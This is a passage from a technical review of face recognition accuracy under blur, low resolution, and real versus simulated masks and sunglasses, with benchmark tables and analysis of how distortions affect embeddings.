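Narayan and Patel also tested FaceMoE on distorted photographs, altering one image in each pair. The figures are verification accuracies. In CFP-FF, both photographs in a pair are frontal.

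| Distortion | LFW | CFP-FF | AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75% | 99.86% | 97.45% |
| Blur, σ = 1 | 99.71% | 99.81% | 97.30% |
| JPEG compression at 30% | 99.6% | 99.65% | 96.93% |
| Blur, σ = 5 | 76.53% | 69.77% | 55.90% |

Light blur made almost no difference. JPEG compression raised the number of errors on the 6,000 LFW pairs from 15 to about 24. The strong blur raised the number to about 1,400 and left AgeDB-30 accuracy close to the 50% that guessing would give. Training on low-resolution faces evidently did not protect the model from a blur this strong.

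In a separate test, they reduced the test photographs to a range of sizes. The results show where accuracy begins to collapse.

| Size in pixels | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 80.8% | 62.4% | 56.2% |
| 12 × 12 | 91.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| 16 × 16 | 96.1% | 80.9% | 70.5% |
| 32 × 32 | 99.6% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| 48 × 48 | 99.7% | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| 96 × 96 | 99.7% | 96.7% | 96.3% |

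Narayan and Patel describe the drop in accuracy across resolutions as minimal. That is fair down to about 48 by 48 pixels, but not for the smallest sizes. At 16 by 16 pixels, the model was still right on 96% of LFW pairs but only 71% of AgeDB-30 pairs, so an LFW score alone would greatly overstate how well it handles low resolution on harder pairs.

FaceMoE reports a "significant drop" in performance when eyes, noses and mouths are covered but gives no figures, so it provides no numerical comparison between the two kinds of distortion. Its description does suggest that low-resolution training did not solve the problem of covered features.

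The improvement on low-resolution images also comes with lower scores on ordinary benchmarks. The clearest comparison uses ViT-B, another vision transformer, with and without the FaceMoE design and low-resolution training. IJB-B, like IJB-C, contains images of mixed quality, and the figures for both are GAR at a FAR of one in 10,000. The TinyFace figures are the share of probes for which the right person ranked first.

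| Model | IJB-B | IJB-C | TinyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ViT-B | 95.18% | 96.87% | 73.57% |
| ViT-B with FaceMoE | 89.75% | 92.08% | 75.85% |

On IJB-C, the share of genuine comparisons that the model rejects rose from 3.1% to 7.9%, although Narayan and Patel call the IJB results comparable. The model gained 2.3 points on TinyFace and more on real surveillance video. This tradeoff may suit a surveillance system, but it would be a poor one for passport checks.

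### The same blur setting at different image sizes

A blur with a σ of 5 nearly destroyed FaceMoE's accuracy but barely affected AdaFace and TransFace in the gallery test. The size of the images when they were blurred could explain much of this difference.

A Gaussian blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, giving a neighbour x pixels away a weight proportional to exp(−x² / 2σ²). Shrinking an image from 224 to 112 pixels halves every distance, so a neighbour that was x pixels away is now u = x/2 pixels away. Substituting x = 2u into the weight for a σ of 5 gives:

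exp(−(2u)² / (2 × 5²)) = exp(−u² / (2 × 2.5²))

When a blurred image is resized, the effective σ of the blur equals the original σ multiplied by the new width and divided by the old width. In a 112-pixel crop with the eyes 36 pixels apart, a σ of 2.5 pixels is about 7% of the distance between the eyes, and a σ of 5 pixels is about 14%.

Bhatta and colleagues used 224-pixel probes with models that take 112-pixel crops. If they blurred the probes at full size, the effective σ at the models' input was 2.5. ArcFace tolerated a σ of 3 in tests by Sarıtaş and Ekenel, so a mild effect at 2.5 is plausible for a strong model.

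Narayan and Patel don't give the size at which they blurred their photographs, but their resolution test gives some indication, because the number of pixels left in a face can be compared whatever the picture's original size. For FaceMoE, blurring with a σ of 5 did slightly more harm than shrinking the face to 8 by 8 pixels. In the gallery test, the same setting did less harm than shrinking it to 28 by 28, so the blur was probably much stronger in the FaceMoE test. A factor of two may not explain the whole difference, because the models, tasks and resizing methods also differed.

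Evidence from another field supports the conversion. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) compared the effects of blurring microscope images of cells before resizing them and after. Once the two blurs were on the same scale, they affected accuracy similarly.

Two studies with two authors in common differ on which resolution a given blur is equivalent to. Tian and colleagues matched a σ of 4.6 to 37 by 37 pixels. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) matched a σ of 4 to 18 by 18 pixels, less than a quarter as many pixels. The studies used different photographs and may have blurred them at different image sizes. Reporting σ as a share of the distance between the eyes would make results much easier to compare.

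### Where newer models still fail

Heavy blur can harm recognition by making a face look less like other photographs of the same person and more like strangers. Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *TransFIRA+*, measured both effects using a 50-layer ArcFace model on IJB-C. For each photograph, they calculated the cosine similarity to the right person's average embedding, and the margin by which this exceeded the similarity to the closest stranger's average embedding. Subtracting the margin from the similarity to the right person gives the similarity to that stranger.

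| Blur | Similarity to the right person | Similarity to the closest stranger | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.634 | 0.298 | 0.335 |
| Light | 0.634 | 0.299 | 0.334 |
| Moderate | 0.604 | 0.315 | 0.289 |
| Heavy | 0.487 | 0.403 | 0.083 |

Light blur had no real effect, while heavy blur removed three quarters of the margin. About 40% of that loss came from increased similarity to strangers. Similarly, noise and grid lines apparently raised the scores of impostor pairs in the 2018 results for VGG-Face.

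Tu and colleagues' result conflicts with the 2023 gallery searches by Bhatta and colleagues, in which blurring only the probes barely changed the similarity scores between different people. If Tu and colleagues also calculated the average embeddings from blurred photographs, the averages of different people may have moved closer together, which would explain the disagreement. They don't state the widths of their blurs, so their "heavy" blur can't be compared with a σ of 5 in other studies.

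AdaFace's tolerance of low resolution also has a limit. Pangelinan and colleagues again tested ways to tell whether a person is in the gallery, using photographs of Black men from MORPH and ten AdaFace models that differed only in their random starting weights. They first tried a similarity threshold chosen for each gallery and image quality, which gave the right answer in more than 99% of cases with clear probes, 87% to 94% at 18 by 18 pixels and only 63% to 72% at 14 by 14.

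No real system could adjust its threshold so precisely, because nobody knows the quality of the next probe in advance. With the threshold fixed at a level that suited clear photographs, the models rejected almost everyone at 14 by 14 pixels, so they accepted no strangers but recognised at most 1.7% of the enrolled people.

The researchers' alternative was to accept a match only when all ten models ranked the same person first. At 14 by 14 pixels, this rule accepted 28% to 46% of the people in the gallery and named at least 97% of them correctly. Its overall accuracy was about the same as the adjusted threshold's, but it missed more people in the gallery and accepted far fewer strangers. The researchers didn't test sunglasses or other coverings, so it is unclear whether all ten models would rank the same wrong person first more often when the eyes are hidden.

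## Real masks, sunglasses and surveillance images compared with simulated ones

Software generated most of the distortions in the tests so far. It can add the same mask or blur to any number of existing photographs and leave everything else unchanged, which makes the results easy to compare. But a simulated mask is only useful as a test if it predicts the errors a real one would cause. For most recent models, simulated masks cause fewer errors than real ones.

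### Sunglasses and masks in web photographs

For *On Recognizing Occluded Faces in the Wild*, Erakın, Demir and Ekenel (2021) collected photographs of politicians, athletes and other public figures from Google's image search. The resulting dataset, Real World Occluded Faces (ROF), has 6,421 uncovered faces, 4,627 faces in sunglasses and 678 in masks. They ran identification tests on 161 people for sunglasses and 67 for masks, with about three uncovered gallery photographs per person. They simulated sunglasses by painting over the eye region of uncovered probe photographs, and simulated masks with MaskTheFace, a free program that fits a mask to the facial landmarks.

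Each figure is the percentage of probes for which the right person ranked first. MobileFaceNet is a small network designed for phones, and the last column gives results for a 50-layer network trained on the VGGFace2 collection.

| Probe | ArcFace, 100 layers | ArcFace, 50 layers | MobileFaceNet | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses test: uncovered | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Sunglasses test: eyes painted over | 98.3 | 95.9 | 83.1 | 75.7 |
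| Sunglasses test: real sunglasses | 86.6 | 84.2 | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| Mask test: uncovered | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Mask test: drawn mask | 99.0 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 94.8 |
| Mask test: real mask | 85.3 | 76.1 | 70.0 | 79.3 |

Painting over the eyes raised the 100-layer ArcFace model's error rate from 0.4% to 1.8%, while real sunglasses raised it to 13.4%. A drawn mask raised it to 1.0% and a real mask to 14.7%. Erakın and colleagues conclude that simulated coverings don't represent real ones.

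The VGGFace2 network is an exception, since it did slightly better with real sunglasses than with painted-over eyes. Painting over the eyes predicted this network's loss with real sunglasses quite well, but greatly underestimated the losses of both ArcFace models.

Some of the difference probably comes from the photographs rather than the coverings. Erakın and colleagues drew the simulated coverings on their photographs of uncovered faces, but the real coverings appear in different photographs. People tend to wear sunglasses outdoors in strong light, and many of the masked photographs probably date from the pandemic, years after some of the gallery pictures. Differences in lighting, pose and age may therefore account for some of the extra errors.

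Photo selection also affects the result. A recognition network filtered out pictures that looked too unlike a reference photograph of the same person, requiring a similarity above 0.5 for uncovered faces but only 0.2 for covered ones. The stricter limit made the uncovered probes easier to recognize, and therefore also the simulated probes made from them. The looser limit removed the hardest photographs of real coverings. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

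*Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) audited a downloaded copy of ROF and found 7,751 files, of which 6,491 were distinct, compared with the 11,726 images listed in 2021. A new test on ROF may therefore not use the same photographs as the 2021 test. The audit also could not confirm that every label was correct. Neither finding shows that the 2021 results are wrong.

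### The same people in real and drawn masks

Recording the same people with and without masks removes many of these differences. In *Masked Face Recognition*, Damer, Boutros and colleagues (2021) asked 48 people to film themselves at home with a webcam on three days, uncovered and in masks of their own choice. The reference images came from the first day's uncovered videos, and the probes came from the other two days' videos. The researchers then drew blue masks on the uncovered probes. A version of the study from the previous year had 24 participants and only real masks.

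They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts impostor pairs as often as it rejects genuine ones. SphereFace is an early margin-based model, and the commercial system comes from Neurotechnology.

| Model | Uncovered | Drawn mask | Real mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| SphereFace | 2.5% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| VGG-Face | 2.4% | 7.7% | 18.9% |
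| Commercial | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Real masks caused more errors than simulated ones in every model, although the difference for SphereFace was tiny. The gap for ArcFace was much smaller than in the web photographs, which supports the suspicion that lighting, pose and age contributed to the ROF result.

For ArcFace, whether real or drawn masks caused more false rejections also depended on the threshold. At a FAR of 1%, the model rejected 3.4% of genuine pairs with real masks and 1.3% with drawn ones. At a FAR of 0.1%, it rejected 4.3% with real masks and 5.5% with drawn ones. With only 48 people, a few pairs of lookalikes can determine a strict threshold, so the reversal may not hold in a larger group.

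ArcFace's average similarity score for genuine pairs fell from 0.70 to 0.51 with drawn masks and to 0.49 with real ones. The drawn masks reproduced about nine tenths of the average drop but fewer than half of the errors, measured by equal error rate. Because errors come from the lowest-scoring genuine pairs, a simulation can match the average drop and still miss many failures.

Masks lowered ArcFace's similarity scores for photographs of the same person, but the average score for impostor pairs (photographs of different people) stayed at about 0.30 throughout. In the 2018 results for VGG-Face and OpenFace, by contrast, an eye band apparently raised the scores of some impostor pairs.

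These error rates exclude photographs in which the detector found no face. The three open models all used the MTCNN detector, which failed in 4.4% of comparisons with real masks and 5.1% with drawn ones, but never with uncovered faces. The commercial system found a face in every photograph. If a passport gate treated each failure as a rejection, and failures were as common among genuine pairs as in all comparisons, ArcFace's rejection rate at 1% FAR would be about 7.7% with real masks and 6.3% with drawn ones. The detector would then cause more rejections than the recognition network.

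Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Face masks and fake masks*, repeated the comparison of real and drawn masks with photographs that 60 volunteers had sent of themselves. FaceNet, ArcFace and two unpublished research models were all worse at telling matching from non-matching pairs with real masks than with drawn ones. *MoDE* (2025), which used 352 photographs of 44 volunteers in masks, also found real coverings harder than artificial ones.

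Mask size might explain part of this. In the photographs Ritchie and colleagues used, real masks covered 48% of the face on average and drawn masks 39%. They found no relation between mask size and the pairs that human participants got wrong, but they did not run the same check on the models, so size could still affect the models' results. They also suggest that real masks vary more in fabric and fit, and can pull the ears forward. A drawn mask fits every face closely and always has the same texture, which may make it easier for a network to ignore.

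The same researchers point out that NIST's tests of masked faces use masks drawn onto photos. The tests may therefore underestimate error rates for people wearing real masks.

### Masks on both photographs

In tests by Tian and colleagues, adding sunglasses to the gallery images recovered part of the lost margin. The same approach has had mixed results with masks. In the webcam study, when both photographs showed real masks, ArcFace's equal error rate rose from 2.8% to 4.7%, while the commercial system's fell from 1.0% to 0.04%.

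Ritchie and colleagues drew a mask on the reference photograph and compared it with a photograph of a person wearing a real mask. This helped the two research models but not the older ArcFace and FaceNet, which became much more likely to declare any pair a match, apparently because masks in both photographs raised their similarity scores. A system that used either older model this way without raising its match threshold would accept more strangers.

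### What training on masked faces gained and cost

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *When Face Recognition Meets Occlusion*, drew masks and glasses on photographs from CASIA-WebFace, a training collection of 494,414 images. They combined the altered images with some of the originals to make a training set of 804,704 images, about half of which showed uncovered faces. They trained one 50-layer ArcFace network on the original collection and another on the new set. The test with real masks used 7,178 pairs of images from the RMFRD collection, half of them showing the same person.

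| Test | Original training | With drawn masks and glasses |
|---|---|---|
| LFW with drawn masks | 60.86% | 97.08% |
| RMFRD, real masks | 63.22% | 78.25% |
| LFW, uncovered | 99.53% | 99.01% |
| CFP-FP, uncovered | 95.56% | 93.58% |
| AgeDB-30, uncovered | 95.15% | 93.27% |

Retraining raised the network's accuracy by 36 percentage points on drawn masks but only 15 on real ones. Before retraining, the network did no worse on real masks than on drawn ones, but afterwards it did 19 points worse. Part of what it learned was probably specific to the drawn masks, although the two tests also used different people and photographs.

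Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on uncovered faces as only about 1 percentage point. But the number of wrongly classified pairs on LFW roughly doubled, from 28 to 59, and errors rose by about 45% on CFP-FP and 39% on AgeDB-30.

The improvement was this large partly because the original network was barely better than guessing on masked faces. The ROF results show that ArcFace models trained on the 5.8 million photographs of MS1MV2 are much more accurate to begin with, so they have less to gain.

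*MFR 2021* (Boutros, Damer and colleagues, 2021) reports a competition that tested 18 entries on home webcam recordings of 47 people in real masks. An ordinary 100-layer ArcFace model rejected 6.0% of genuine pairs at 1% FAR. The best entry, trained with masks drawn on half of its photographs, rejected 5.1%. The organisers count ten entries that beat the ordinary model, but their results table lists eleven with a lower rejection rate.

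One team tested two 100-layer ArcFace networks, one trained with masked faces and one without, on 500,000 photographs with masks drawn on. At 1% FAR, the network with mask training rejected 5.68% of genuine pairs and the other rejected 5.75%. At 0.1% FAR, the rates were 6.28% and 7.27%. The networks' training sets also differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mask training, but the benefit was evidently small.

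Photographs of real masks may be more useful per training image than drawn masks. Erakın, Demir and Ekenel fine-tuned an ArcFace model on ROF and another small collection, which together have fewer than 1,000 masked faces. Their model rejected 5.58% of genuine pairs, about the same as entries trained on at least hundreds of thousands of drawn masks.

A larger contest shows the possible cost of mask training more clearly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Face Recognition Challenge*, compared 3,211 photographs of celebrities in real masks with uncovered photographs, at a FAR of one in 100,000. The score for each entry combined the share of genuine pairs it rejected in masked and uncovered comparisons:

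score = 0.25 × masked error + 0.75 × uncovered error

The leaderboard lists the score and the uncovered error, so the masked error follows from the formula. The winner scored 9.80% with an uncovered error of 3.93%, which gives a masked error of (9.80 − 0.75 × 3.93) / 0.25, or about 27%. The runner-up had an uncovered error of only 1.62% but a masked error of about 36%.

At a checkpoint that compared everyone with an uncovered photograph, the winner would reject fewer people overall than the runner-up only if more than about 22% wore masks. Below that share, the runner-up's advantage on uncovered faces would outweigh its extra errors on masked ones.

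The two entries may differ in more than their mask training, so the leaderboard alone can't show that this training caused the difference. However, *Towards Large-scale Masked Face Recognition* (2023) supports that explanation, reporting that a larger share of masked training images worsens recognition of uncovered faces.

### From masks to other coverings

Training on masks may also help with scarves, hats or sunglasses. *Beyond Masks* (2022) tested methods designed for masks and methods designed for any face covering, using five datasets of masked faces and four of faces with various coverings. It concluded that the mask methods also work on other coverings "when the occlusions are of a reasonable size".

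Neto, Boutros and colleagues (2022) reported a less encouraging result from a competition in the same year, *OCFR 2022*. They drew sunglasses, hats, carnival masks, books and other objects on LFW photographs, and used ElasticFace, another margin-based model, for comparison. The figures are equal error rates for pairs in which only one photograph has a covering.

| Model | Uncovered | One covering | Two coverings |
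|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, aligned using the uncovered photograph | 0.3% | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| ElasticFace, not aligned | 2.5% | 8.6% | 23.0% |
| AdaFace, not aligned | 1.0% | 3.9% | 15.7% |
| ArcFace, fine-tuned on real masks and sunglasses | 0.3% | 10.4% | 23.2% |

An AdaFace model with no special training for coverings made far fewer errors than the ArcFace model fine-tuned on real masks and sunglasses. At first sight, that fine-tuning did not prepare ArcFace for the drawn objects.

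Alignment is another possible explanation. The fine-tuned model had to find the landmarks on the covered face, and a hat or book could have put them in the wrong place. The AdaFace entry used only a box around the face, which the organisers had located in the uncovered original. The same ElasticFace network made five times as many errors on faces with a single covering when it could not use landmarks from the uncovered photograph, so most of its loss of accuracy came from the wrong crop rather than the missing features.

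With two coverings, the equal error rate was 13% even when the face was correctly aligned. Too little of the face may remain visible for any change in alignment or training to compensate. This is consistent with the limit on size in *Beyond Masks*.

### Surveillance images and computed blur

Simulated blur is harder to check against real images than a mask drawn onto a photo. A webcam can photograph a volunteer with and without a real mask, but a surveillance camera rarely captures both sharp and poor images of the same face. Narayan and Patel note that low-resolution collections mostly lack such pairs.

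Surveillance images are reported to suffer from atmospheric turbulence, motion blur, overexposure and covered features, often with unfavourable poses. Gaussian blur imitates only one part of this. Sarıtaş and Ekenel found that degradations do more harm in combination, so a test with blur alone will probably underestimate a surveillance system's errors.

The available scores suggest that real low-resolution images are harder to recognize than simulated ones, but the comparison is not conclusive. The best models rank the right person first for about 76% of TinyFace probes, an error rate of 24%. When Bhatta and colleagues shrank MORPH portraits to 28 by 28 pixels, ArcFace's error rate for women was a little over 10%. But TinyFace faces average 20 by 16 pixels, less than half the pixel count of the shrunken portraits, and the galleries also differ.

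The difference in size alone could be decisive. In tests by Pangelinan and colleagues, AdaFace's accuracy dropped steeply as resolution fell from 18 by 18 to 14 by 14 pixels. Because a few pixels can matter this much, the TinyFace score can't be used to separate errors caused by low resolution from those caused by other defects of real images.

FaceMoE was trained on real low-resolution faces but still lost accuracy under strong simulated blur. Its developers found that models respond to fine details such as skin texture in sharp images, and to the broad shape of the face in poor ones. A heavily blurred portrait may retain different cues from a small surveillance image.

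Restoring the image before recognition is also risky. Narayan and Patel cite studies in which super-resolution, which generates a sharper version of a small image, added false details that changed the person's apparent identity.

Face recognition can work well on real photographs. Kim and colleagues' survey reports that the best system in a NIST test missed the right person in only 0.13% of searches when it compared border photographs with a gallery of 12.4 million. That system may not be open-source, but the contrast with TinyFace is striking. Travellers at a border face the camera at close range, which evidently matters more than the size of the gallery.

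### Can a quality score predict the errors?

Many systems calculate a quality score for each photograph before comparing it with another. The score is meant to show how useful the photograph will be for recognition, so that an operator can retake it if necessary.

*The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* (2021) applied several such measures to faces in real and drawn masks. Faces in drawn masks scored slightly higher on every measure, in line with their lower error rates. But the two sets of scores overlapped strongly, so a single photograph's score is weak evidence of which kind of mask it shows or how many errors to expect.

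The paper reports that ArcFace's equal error rate was 58.57% lower with drawn masks than with real ones. Damer and colleagues found exactly the same reduction, so both papers almost certainly used the same data. The agreement between quality and accuracy therefore does not independently confirm the webcam results.

Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that more recent tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency show that poor scores don't always predict matching failures. Singal links this to better recognition models. The AdaFace and TransFace results fit that account, since both models lost little accuracy on photographs blurred enough to look poor to a human viewer.

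A quality score for one photograph also can't reflect the quality of the photograph it is compared with. Zhu and colleagues compared masked faces with two sets of unmasked photographs, one like those on identity documents and one from everyday settings. The scoring formula implies that the winning entry rejected about 19% of genuine pairs with the document-style photographs and 33% with the everyday ones. A quality score calculated from the masked photograph alone would have been the same in both cases.

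## What noise, blur and covered features do inside a model

A distortion can move the embeddings of one person's photographs apart, so that the system misses a match, or move the embeddings of different people closer together, so that the system accepts a stranger. The genuine accept rate (GAR) at a fixed false accept rate (FAR) reflects both errors, because when false matches increase, the threshold that genuine pairs have to reach must rise to keep the FAR fixed.

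The first effect is less surprising. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) found in its measurements that lower image quality spreads one person's embeddings more widely. The second effect needs more explanation, since blurring a face doesn't make it resemble any particular stranger.

### Why unrecognisable faces end up close together

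In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 training photographs, damaged a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation, warping or coverings, and then grouped all the embeddings by distance. The damaged faces formed a single cluster more than 100 times larger than any other, rather than staying near other photographs of the same person or scattering between people.

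Faces cropped from everyday scenes produced a similar cluster, which mixed blurred, dark, tiny and partly covered faces. These pictures don't look alike, so visual similarity can't fully explain why they cluster. The cluster also appeared in networks with other losses, training sets and depths.

A simple model shows how such a cluster affects scores. Suppose that u is the direction of the cluster's centre and that a degraded photograph has the embedding

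f = a·u + √(1 − a²)·g

where g is the part unrelated to u, which carries the identity, and a is the strength of the shared mark. If two strangers' identity parts are unrelated, their degraded photographs score a². If a clean photograph has no component along u, its score against a degraded photograph of the same person is √(1 − a²) times the match between the identity parts.

Deng and colleagues treated a face as unrecognisable when *a* exceeded 0.4. At that value, the shared mark alone gives two different people a score of 0.16, but it lowers the score between a distorted and a clean photograph of the same person by only 8%. Larger drops in same-person scores must come mostly from damage to the identity part. In the large network that Dai and colleagues measured, 99.9% of comparisons between different people scored below about 0.15. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but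 even a modest shared mark could produce false matches at a strict threshold.

Deng and colleagues tested the practical effect by counting every pair with an unrecognisable face as a non-match. At a FAR of one in 100,000, the share of genuine pairs rejected fell from 45.4% to 18.9%. At a fixed threshold, this rule can only reject more pairs, so the improvement must have come from a lower threshold. The threshold could fall because the rule had removed high-scoring pairs of strangers, the same kind of pair that probably raised VGG-Face's threshold in the 2018 study.

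In a second experiment, they subtracted the shared direction from every embedding:

f′ = f − (f·u)u

They rescaled the results to length 1 and averaged the embeddings of each person's images. The table gives the share of genuine comparisons rejected on IJB-C.

| FAR | Original embeddings | Shared direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.40% | 6.44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.68% | 4.10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.64% | 2.55% |
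| 1 in 100 | 1.41% | 1.44% |

Almost all the benefit comes at strict thresholds, which depend on a few high-scoring pairs of different people. This is direct evidence that the shared direction causes errors, although some of the gain may come from cleaner averages rather than fewer chance matches between individual poor photographs. Giving poor images less weight in the average worked about as well.

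The explanation for why the cluster forms is still a conjecture. Deng and colleagues suggest that telling faces apart depends on fine differences, so a large disturbance moves a picture outside the range of faces the network learned to separate. They found similar clusters in networks that match pedestrians or clothes, tasks that also depend on fine differences, but they didn't test the idea by varying how fine those differences were.

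### How noise passes through the layers

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum of nearby pixels. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 28 brightness levels, about the strength of the 2018 bit noise, a filter that averages nine pixels reduces the noise to 28/√9, or about 9 levels. A filter that detects fine edges by subtracting a pixel from its neighbour increases the noise to 28 × √2, or about 40 levels.

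VGG-Face then sets negative responses to zero. If the noise follows a bell curve, this raises its average from zero to about 16 levels. The network also keeps only the largest of several neighbouring responses, which favours the noise peaks. Later layers so receive a steady signal of fine texture across the whole face, whoever is in the picture. This calculation assumes an idealised filter, but it suggests how noise could add a shared component to strangers' embeddings.

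Goswami and colleagues saw filters that responded mainly to distortion, which fits this account. They argue that each layer builds on the previous one and so carries the noise forward, and that the same sensitivity that helps a network with clean faces makes it fragile with noisy ones. Their selective dropout test is stronger evidence than the filter images, but it combined several distortions, so it doesn't show how much of the damage from noise passes through those filters.

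Kang and colleagues passed distorted LFW photographs through three face-restoration programs, then repeated the recognition test. The table shows the average change in accuracy across 19 models, in percentage points.

| Distortion | GFPGAN | CodeFormer | DiffBIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | +20.7 | +22.3 | +18.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +8.9 | +8.2 | +4.0 |
| Defocus blur | −1.3 | −2.8 | −7.6 |
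| Randomly placed ellipses | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The noisy images evidently still contained information about identity that most of the networks could use only after a restoration program had cleaned them. Restoration did not recover what blur and coverings had removed, and the detail the programs invented may have made recognition worse. However, all three programs lowered AdaFace's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, by between 0.5 and 7 points.

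Kang and colleagues attribute the harm from noise partly to an "over-reliance on high-frequency phase". Any picture can be written as a sum of striped waves. A wave's frequency is how closely its stripes are packed, and its phase is where they fall, so high-frequency phase describes where the fine detail in a picture is.

This explanation is a conjecture. The plot cited as evidence flattens the embeddings into two dimensions and shows that they move after distortion, but it contains no information about frequency or phase. A proper test would shift the phase of the fine waves, leave their amplitude unchanged and measure the loss of accuracy.

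The study's own compression results cast some doubt on this explanation. JPEG compression discards much of a picture's fine detail, yet all 19 models averaged above 95% accuracy on compressed photographs. The fine detail that noise adds can disrupt a network even if the network doesn't rely much on the fine detail of the original face.

### What blur takes away

Blur does the reverse of noise, since it removes fine detail and adds none. A Gaussian blur multiplies the amplitude of a wave by

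exp(−2π²σ² / λ²)

where λ is the wavelength, the distance from one stripe to the next. Take a σ of 2.5 pixels in a 112-pixel crop with the eyes 36 pixels apart. A wave 20 pixels long keeps 73% of its strength, one 10 pixels long keeps 29%, and one 5 pixels long keeps less than 1%. The broad layout of the face survives, while eyelids, the edges of the brows and skin texture largely disappear.

Low resolution cuts off fine detail more sharply. An image can't represent wavelengths shorter than two of its pixels, so shrinking a 112-pixel crop to 28 pixels removes all wavelengths shorter than 8 of the original pixels.

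The formula is exact, but it doesn't show which wavelengths a network needs to tell similar people apart. The S-shaped curves that Nakamura fitted to five models are consistent with light blur removing detail the models can do without and stronger blur removing detail they need. Filtering out one band of wavelengths at a time would test this more directly.

### Embedding length as a sign of quality

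The programs that compare faces scale every embedding to length 1, but the original length is also informative. MagFace uses it during training by replacing ArcFace's fixed margin with one that grows with the length:

s·cos(θ + m(ℓ))

Here ℓ is the length of the embedding, and another term in the loss falls as ℓ grows. A longer embedding must also meet a larger margin. The model can meet that margin for a clear photograph, but for a poor one the loss is lower with a short embedding. AdaFace also uses embedding length to estimate image quality when it sets its margin.

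Because the comparison discards the length, a short embedding doesn't lower a score by itself. It is a symptom of missing evidence.

In *On the Effect of Atmospheric Turbulence in the Feature Space*, Robbins and Boult tested how reliable this symptom is. They applied 20 strengths of simulated turbulence to photographs from LFW, AgeDB and CFP and computed the embeddings with a 50-layer MagFace network. For comparison, they blurred the same photographs with a σ of up to 10, which reduced accuracy as much as the strongest turbulence did.

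The embeddings became steadily shorter as blur increased. As turbulence increased, they shortened up to a strength of 1.5, then lengthened until about 3, while accuracy kept falling. In one comparison, the embeddings of photographs at turbulence strengths of 1 and 4 had the same average length, although accuracy was 91.10% at strength 1 and 61.97% at strength 4. A quality check based on length would have treated the two sets alike.

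Robbins and Boult conclude that the network responds to features warped by turbulence as if they were useful, an effect they call "feature defection". Their maps of activity in an intermediate layer, averaged over 1,000 images, fit this account. Strong blur left little activity, but strong turbulence produced a lot, much of it around the eyebrows. They did not remove the warped edges to see whether the embeddings recovered, so the evidence for the cause is indirect. They also used only simulated turbulence.

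Their distance measurements help explain a disagreement between earlier studies. The distances between strongly turbulent photographs of different people shrank, but these photographs stayed far from clean photographs of strangers. The distance between clean and turbulent photographs of the same person grew steadily. Distortion in only one photograph of a pair should therefore cause mostly missed matches, while distortion in both can also cause false matches.

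Earlier results fit this pattern. ArcFace's scores for pairs of strangers barely changed when Bhatta and colleagues blurred only the probes, or when only one photograph showed a mask in the webcam study by Damer and colleagues. When both photographs showed masks, two older models tested by Ritchie and colleagues became more likely to mistake two strangers for the same person. The 2018 study also included pairs in which both photographs were distorted, which could account for the high-scoring pairs of strangers that its results imply.

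### What a covering removes and what it adds

Covering a feature removes the evidence in that region and puts an object in its place. Real models don't fully ignore the object, so they lose more than the hidden evidence. In Tian and colleagues' sunglasses experiment, about a third of the lost margin came from the mismatch with uncovered gallery faces, and most of the rest presumably came from the hidden eyes.

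Saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture affects a score, also suggest that the network treats a covering as evidence against a match, when it should treat it as missing information. The maps in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) mark masked regions as places where two faces differ, and those in *Discriminative Deep Feature Visualization for Explainable Face Recognition* (2023) highlight coverings as dissimilar.

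When part of a face is covered, networks can still use the features that remain visible. In example pairs from *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023), a model matched masked faces mainly by the eyes, and faces in sunglasses by the mouth and nose. The model matched these pairs correctly, so they don't show what happens when it fails.

Hiding features can also make strangers look less alike to a model. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that the most influential regions are usually the nose and eyes, and that masking them sharply lowers the scores of impostor pairs as well as genuine ones. If two strangers have similar eyes, hiding the eyes removes the similarity that could cause a false match. A covering can therefore raise or lower the score of two strangers, depending on what it hides and whether the other photograph has a similar covering.

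### Do maps of the face explain the harm from an eye band?

*Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* maps the image regions that influence nine open-source models, including ArcFace, CosFace and VGG-16 networks. The researchers compared pairs of photographs of the same person and calculated how a small change in each internal response would affect the similarity score. They multiplied this gradient by the response itself, kept only positive values, and added up the results for each position. A second program labelled each position by feature, such as nose, lip or hair.

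They published separate results for ten people. Averaged over those ten, the most influential 1% of pixels lay in these regions:

| Region | Share of the most influential pixels |
|---|---|
| Facial skin outside the named features | 52.5% |
| Nose | 20.6% |
| Eyes and eyebrows | 7.8% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.4% |
| Mouth and lips | 2.7% |

To check the maps, the researchers covered the selected pixels. This lowered the similarity score by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for the same number of random pixels. The maps therefore identify pixels that matter to the score, at least when those pixels are covered.

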